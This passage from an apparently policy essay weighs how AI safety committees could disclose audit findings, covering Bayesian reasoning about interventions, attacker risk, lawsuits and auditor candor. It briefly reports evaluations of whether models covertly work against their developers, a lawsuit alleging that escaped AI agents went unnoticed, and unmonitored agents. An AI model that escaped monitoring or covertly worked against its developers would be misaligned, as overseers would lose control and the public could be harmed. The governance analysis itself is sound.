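Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working committee has a 70% chance of producing at least one documented intervention in a year, and a ceremonial committee has a 10% chance. A published account of an intervention then multiplies the odds that the committee works by seven (70% ÷ 10%). A year without a documented intervention divides those odds by three, because the chance of such a year is 30% for a working committee and 90% for a ceremonial one.

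An outsider who was initially 50% confident that the committee worked would be about 88% confident (odds of 7 to 1) after reading one account, or 25% confident (odds of 1 to 3) after a year without one. An outsider who started at 20% would reach about 64% after one account.

Silence is evidence only if the company would have published an intervention had there been one. Suppose it publishes only half of them, chosen at random. The chance of a published account in a given year falls to 0.35 for a working committee and 0.05 for a ceremonial one. An account is still seven times as likely from a working committee, but a silent year now multiplies the odds that the committee works by only about 0.68 (0.65 ÷ 0.95), so someone who began with even odds would still be 41% confident that it does. If the company never publishes such accounts, its silence is not evidence. A company with a good committee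 therefore gains from promising in advance to publish every intervention, while a ceremonial committee under the same promise would lose some credibility each year it had nothing to publish.

The factor of seven also depends on faked interventions being rare. Once companies know that outsiders look for interventions, a ceremonial committee could arrange one, for example by "delaying" a model that wasn't ready. If this raised the ceremonial committee's chance from 0.1 to 0.5, an account would multiply the odds by only 1.4. Details reduce this problem because outsiders can check them. If the committee asked for a new test of a safeguard, the auditor can confirm that the test happened, that management had planned to release the model without it, and that the result could have gone either way.

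For the same reason, a second account the following year shouldn't automatically multiply the odds by seven again. A company that staged the first account can easily stage another.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

Some findings would be dangerous to publish. If a company announced that agents using a particular browsing tool ran without a monitor, people who wanted to misuse its agents would know which ones to target. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details of AI safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that public transparency alone therefore can't establish whether a company's claims are true.

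The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold descriptions of open defects, but a poor one for withholding the counts. An attacker learns very little from a statement that a company has four critical findings, two of them more than 90 days old. If a category contains only one defect, such as a failed biosecurity filter, the company can combine that category with others.

A safety committee could publish many sensitive findings after a delay. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The committee could publish a short description of each critical finding once the auditor has confirmed that the problem is fixed. It could also set a date after which the company needs a regulator's agreement, or at least the committee's recorded consent, to keep an unfixed problem secret. Otherwise, the company could keep its worst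 problems secret by never fixing them.

A few details may have to stay secret permanently. For example, a way of wording requests that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models, including older ones that nobody will repair. The company has to redact these details, which leaves open who decides what to remove. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), Illinois lets developers redact the public copy of an audit, but the auditors see the unredacted material under security protocols.

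OpenAI has agreed to more detailed terms with some of its outside assessors. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot projects with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said these projects support its commitments under the accord.

Apollo, which will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, plans to publish two reports. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. This is a good rule for safety committees to copy, because it lets readers tell "we found no problem" from "we can't show you the evidence".

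Another, less comfortable term bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, and the logs for that week are gone. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but an auditor should still be able to give the engineer's account to the safety committee.

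Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise of evaluators with employee-like access. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. None of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the first thing an auditor reporting to a board committee would examine. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

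### Would disclosure invite lawsuits?

Company lawyers will object that anyone suing after an accident could cite an overdue finding as proof that the directors knew about the danger. They are right, and that risk is part of the purpose of disclosure, because directors who expect a finding to be cited in court have a strong reason to ask whether the company has fixed the problem.

Silence doesn't protect a company from lawsuits either. On the day OpenAI announced its outside assessors, California sued the nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments,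 while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The state's case depends partly on the alleged gap between a general assurance and what was happening inside the company. A company that had published "two critical findings about monitoring, one overdue" would have been harder to accuse of misleading anyone, though easier to accuse of negligence. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state also complained that OpenAI answered subpoenas with only "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

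Legislators could reduce the legal risk of publishing findings without ending disclosure. In US courts, if a shop puts a handrail on its stairs after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the new handrail to prove that the shop was negligent, because allowing this could discourage repairs. A state could likewise bar the use of a published finding as proof of fault, but only if the company repaired the defect by its deadline. Illinois's law instead gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, though someone harmed by a model might still be able to sue under other laws.

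### Would disclosure make auditors less candid?

The objection that disclosure discourages candor is harder to answer. If internal auditors soften their assessments for an audit committee, as they did in the experiment by Norman and colleagues, they may be even more reluctant to call a finding critical when the public will see the number of critical findings. Directors may also ask fewer naive questions if they think the minutes will become public.

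Companies can protect much of this candour by publishing counts and outcomes but not minutes, names or individual opinions. Publishing counts will still create pressure to grade findings as less severe. If a company has to publish critical findings but not serious ones, we should expect many critical findings to be graded as serious. Publishing the counts for every grade, along with the number of downgrades, makes this easier to detect but doesn't remove the incentive.

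A regulator with access to the working papers could compare the grades with the evidence, as bank examiners can, and still keep dangerous details secret. The regulator would need staff who understand AI, and none of the three state laws gives an agency this role. In Illinois, the agency that handles safety incident reports is also responsible for emergency management and homeland security.

If disclosure goes only to a regulator, the public has to trust that the regulator acts. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors learned about its open supervisory findings only after it had failed. The regulator should therefore also publish some information, such as the number of critical findings at each company that are more than 90 days old.

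A workable division might look like this:

| Information | Safety committee | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts by severity, age and verified repair | Every meeting | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Description of a critical finding | Within hours | Within days | After verified repair, or by a fixed date unless the regulator agrees to wait |
| Details that would help an attacker | When needed for a decision | On secure premises | Never, but with a note that something is missing |
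| Reasons for delaying a release | Recorded at the time | On request | In the next yearly report |
| Minutes and names of staff | Full access | During an investigation | Not published |

Companies could start disclosing most of the items in the public column before any regulator exists. Until then, the safety committee would have to decide when a finding was too dangerous to publish. The external auditor could state in its yearly report how often the committee had withheld findings and whether the auditor agreed with those decisions.
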